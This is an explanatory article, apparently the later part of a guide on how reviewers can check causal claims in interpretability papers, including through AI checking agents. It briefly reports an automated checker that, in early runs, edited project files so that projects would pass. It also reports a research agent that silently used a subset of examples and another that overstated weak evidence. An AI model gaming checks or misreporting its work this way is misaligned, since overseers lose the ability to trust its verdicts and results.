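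So strong wording is common, but the exact rate depends heavily on the rater and the procedure, and also on the coding rules. The raters treated "may encode" as if it said "encodes", and they counted "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even if the paper later mentioned that other circuits might exist. The rules aren't entirely consistent. The audit places "encodes" at the top level, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, so a probing paper that used the word would fail the audit but pass the checklist. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the audit as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

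A reviewer can avoid arguing about wording by rewriting the claim as a description of the experiment. In the invented paper, "decides" suggests that the head is necessary, and "the mechanism" suggests that no other mechanism exists, but the researchers tested neither. Their evidence supports a narrower claim: "On these prompts, patching head 11.4 moves the first-word score 70% of the way towards refusal."

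Even if this sentence is true, we learn little from it about how the model normally refuses unless some assumptions hold. For example, the patch mustn't activate a path that the model wouldn't otherwise use. Lin and Liu (2026) want papers to list such assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. Their position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audits ten well-known papers. None had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating what else had to be true, and three partly did so.

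This is weak evidence about the whole field. Lin and Liu deliberately selected the ten papers, and only one person coded them. A dedicated section is also a convention from economics that few interpretability researchers would think to follow. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they read only titles, abstracts and basic details, where a section of the main text wouldn't appear. Lin and Liu also write that the IOI study patched ten heads and never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways, but its circuit has 26 heads and it reported backup heads. Their question is still a good one for reviewers: what would have to be true for this experiment to support this claim?

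### The plan, the failures and the exclusions

The next two checks require only the registration, the paper and perhaps a spreadsheet. In the example, the registered plan required an average score of at least 0.5 over 24 templates, but the paper reports 0.70 over 20 and doesn't mention the other four.

Without a plan, the 0.70 would be only exploratory. Because there is one here, a reviewer can check whether the missing templates could change the verdict, even without seeing their data. The scores for the 20 reported templates add up to 20 × 0.70 = 14, and an average of 0.5 over all 24 needs a total of only 12. The claim would fail only if the missing four averaged below −0.5, which would mean that the patch pushed the model strongly away from refusal.

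Suppose the repository does contain the four templates, and they average 0.15. The full result is then

(20 × 0.70 + 4 × 0.15) / 24 = 0.61

The claim passes, but the effect is smaller than the paper reports. If the researchers had removed the templates for a fault they found before seeing any scores, such as a wrongly recorded answer, 0.70 would be the right figure.

A reader can also check the conclusion against the paper's own numbers without running any code. *The Story is Not the Science* describes an AI agent's replication of the IOI study. The agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the circuit, but the circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's, so on average it favored the wrong name. In another AI-written project, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating a random one, which also counts against the project's claim.

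### Running the code

The researchers behind *The Story is Not the Science* built MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that checks interpretability projects by running their code as well as reading the paper. It answers yes-or-no questions of three kinds:

- *Coherence:* do the plan, code, results and conclusions agree, and does the project report its uncertainty?
- *Reproducibility:* does the code run and do what the researchers describe, and does a fresh replication give similar results?
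- *Generalisability:* can a finding be confirmed on at least one new example and one new model, and can a new method be applied to a similar task?

The agent that repeats the experiment can't see the original report, so it can't copy the results. Another agent then compares the two versions and allows a difference of up to 5%.

The researchers tested the system on 30 projects. AI agents had written 20 of them, half replicating known results and half exploring open questions. The other ten were published human work. Three of the researchers answered the same questions by hand, one person per project.

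MechEvalAgent agreed with the human judges on more than 80% of the answers. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the humans found, and 51 that they missed. When it did not run the code, agreement fell to about 45% and it flagged too many failures.

| Type of problem | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| At least one reproducibility check failed | Over 90% of projects |
| At least one coherence check failed | 80% of projects |
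| No adequate measure of uncertainty or significance | 80% of projects |
| The code doesn't follow the plan | 23.3% of projects |
| Choices or conclusions lack justification | 23.3% of projects |
| The effect is too small to support the conclusion | 6.7% of projects |
| Checks of the code itself | 60% on average |

The 90% figure overstates the problem. One of the reproducibility checks is for repeated blocks of code, which are untidy but don't make a result wrong. The human judges agreed with the system on that check only 30% to 40% of the time. The system also ran three times on each project and recorded a failure if any run found one, which makes false alarms more likely. When the researchers required two of the three runs to find a failure, agreement with the human judges rose to 89.4%.

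The 51 extra problems also call for some caution, because the system's own developers judged its output, rating its assessments above 4.7 out of 5. The count of 51 is probably right, even though averages in an appendix would imply 137 extra problems, because 137 is almost exactly the number that humans and agents found between them (138).

Checking the code can reveal serious problems. One published project reported results on resistance to attacks, but its repository contained no code for the attacks. An AI-written study of how GPT-2 completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's logits and the model's, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three runs. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it, and the human judge hadn't noticed.

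The real fault is the undisclosed subset. If the correlation was calculated across those 20 examples, its 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.85, which includes 0.72. A fixed tolerance of 5% was far too strict for such a small sample, though here it happened to expose an omission.

In the refusal example, suppose the code runs and returns 0.61 for all 24 templates. The reader can now believe that this analysis gives this number on these prompts. If the code didn't run, the claim could still be true, but the reviewer could reasonably ask for a working version before spending more time on it.

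### New prompts and a second analysis

MechEvalAgent's test of generalisability is weak because one successful example is enough to pass. A reviewer can run a stronger test with a few new templates, including some that the claim should cover but the researchers didn't try.

For the refusal claim, the reviewer writes six templates with five pairs of prompts each. The four templates with direct requests average 0.59, and the two that put the request inside a role-play average 0.12. This is enough to restrict the claim to direct requests until someone tests more, though two templates can't show how the head behaves in role-play generally.

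The last check changes one important choice in the analysis. The paper measured only the first word of the answer, but the claim is about refusing. The reviewer therefore lets the model finish its answers and counts refusals. It refuses 90% of the harmful requests, 5% of the harmless ones, and 39% of the harmless ones after patching:

(39 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 0.40

This falls short of the registered 0.5, although the plan applied that threshold to a different measure. The reader can believe that the head's output pushes the first word strongly towards refusal on direct requests, but usually not enough to produce a refusal. We don't know whether the head is necessary for refusal, because nobody has yet disabled it on harmful requests. Mahale's filing rule would require many such analyses, but a reviewer with one day should choose the one most likely to change the conclusion.

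Sometimes the best second analysis is a test of someone else's explanation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers about how neural networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining elements, such as performing one shuffle after another. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one mechanism in 2023, and Stander and colleagues proposed a conflicting one in 2024. Both looked credible. In 2025, Wu and colleagues combined them in a single framework and found that each was partly right, but that their results weren't comparable because the experiments used different methods.

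A reviewer who saw only one of these papers could have worked through the whole list without discovering the conflict. When a rival explanation exists, the reviewer should ask for both explanations to be tested in an experiment where they predict different results.

Lan and colleagues argue that this kind of checking should continue after publication. They propose a shared platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms too small for a paper, and gradually turn the useful ones into guidelines. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on, so it could alert everyone following a claim if one of its assumptions turned out to be false.

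Much of this discussion already takes place on forums and in private messages, where later readers may never find it. A platform would need active reviewers to be useful, but few researchers get credit for checking other people's work. Lan and colleagues hope that public reviewing portfolios will attract reviewers, but they haven't yet recruited users or tested the idea.

### Can AI agents do the checking?

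AI agents can now produce interpretability studies faster than people can review them, so an obvious response is to automate the checking. MechEvalAgent, an automated checker, usually took less than half an hour to check an AI-written project and about an hour to check a human-written one.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, tried something harder. They gave their system the central claims of 16 interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and asked it to design and run its own tests. Three human experts scored the attempts on four aspects:

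| Aspect | Mechanist's score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Experimental design | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of results | 86.5% |

Human experts scored Claude Code, a general coding agent, roughly 9 to 13 points lower than Mechanist. The gaps were smaller in the language-model judges' scores, perhaps because the human experts noticed subtler mistakes. In one steering experiment, Mechanist used the required method, while Claude Code substituted another.

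These percentages rate the quality of the tests, not the share of claims that held up. Part of the score depends on whether the system's interpretation agreed with the original paper or plausibly explained any difference. All 16 claims came from existing papers, and the evaluation doesn't report how often the system would reject a false claim, which matters more to a reviewer than these percentages.

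A failed automated replication is also hard to interpret, because the fault may lie with the agent. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine learning papers. When the code, data and weights were all available, the best agent succeeded on 41% of papers. Without code, the best rate was 15%. None of the four was among the strongest models available, and failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so stronger agents may do much better. In social science, *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found that agents working without the original code also had trouble reproducing whole tables and papers accurately.

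Suppose a reviewer thinks a claim is as likely to be sound as not, and an agent reproduces 41% of sound claims and 5% of unsound ones. A success raises the probability that the claim is sound to

0.41 / (0.41 + 0.05) = 89%

A failure lowers it only to

0.59 / (0.59 + 0.95) = 38%

With an agent like this, a success is informative, but a failure mostly means that someone should look at the logs.

A successful replication is less convincing if the checker is likely to repeat the researcher's mistakes. MechEvalAgent deliberately uses the same model for the replication, in a fresh session. If the model makes the same mistake about a metric both times, the numbers will match and both will be wrong. Rerunning the original code also repeats any mistakes in it. It's safer to have a different model write the analysis from the plan, without seeing the original code. Checkers can also be too lenient.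 In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass, and its developers had to restrict its access.

Judging which problems matter is harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 in model credits each. The agents handled nearly all the engineering themselves, but researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tested a few possible signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

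In the same study, other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, such as the use of hand-picked test cases. But the AI reviewers listed these alongside many minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. Since both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the low ratings reflected good judgement or whether the AI reviewers would have rejected any paper.

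Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written them. In a post about the study, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on how fast AI will progress. They repeated one experiment with a different model and software and saw nearly all the same failures. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers plan to test newer models.

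For now, agents are most useful to reviewers for jobs with a clear answer, such as rerunning code, comparing tables and finding prompts the paper left out. The reviewer still has to decide whether the experiment bears on the claim and which objection matters most. Before relying on a checker, a journal or laboratory could try it on sound projects with and without planted faults, such as four dropped templates or a changed metric. Salunkhe and colleagues mention another safeguard, used in a 2026 reproduction challenge at the machine learning conference ICML, where the organisers did their own check whenever an agent claimed to have refuted a result.
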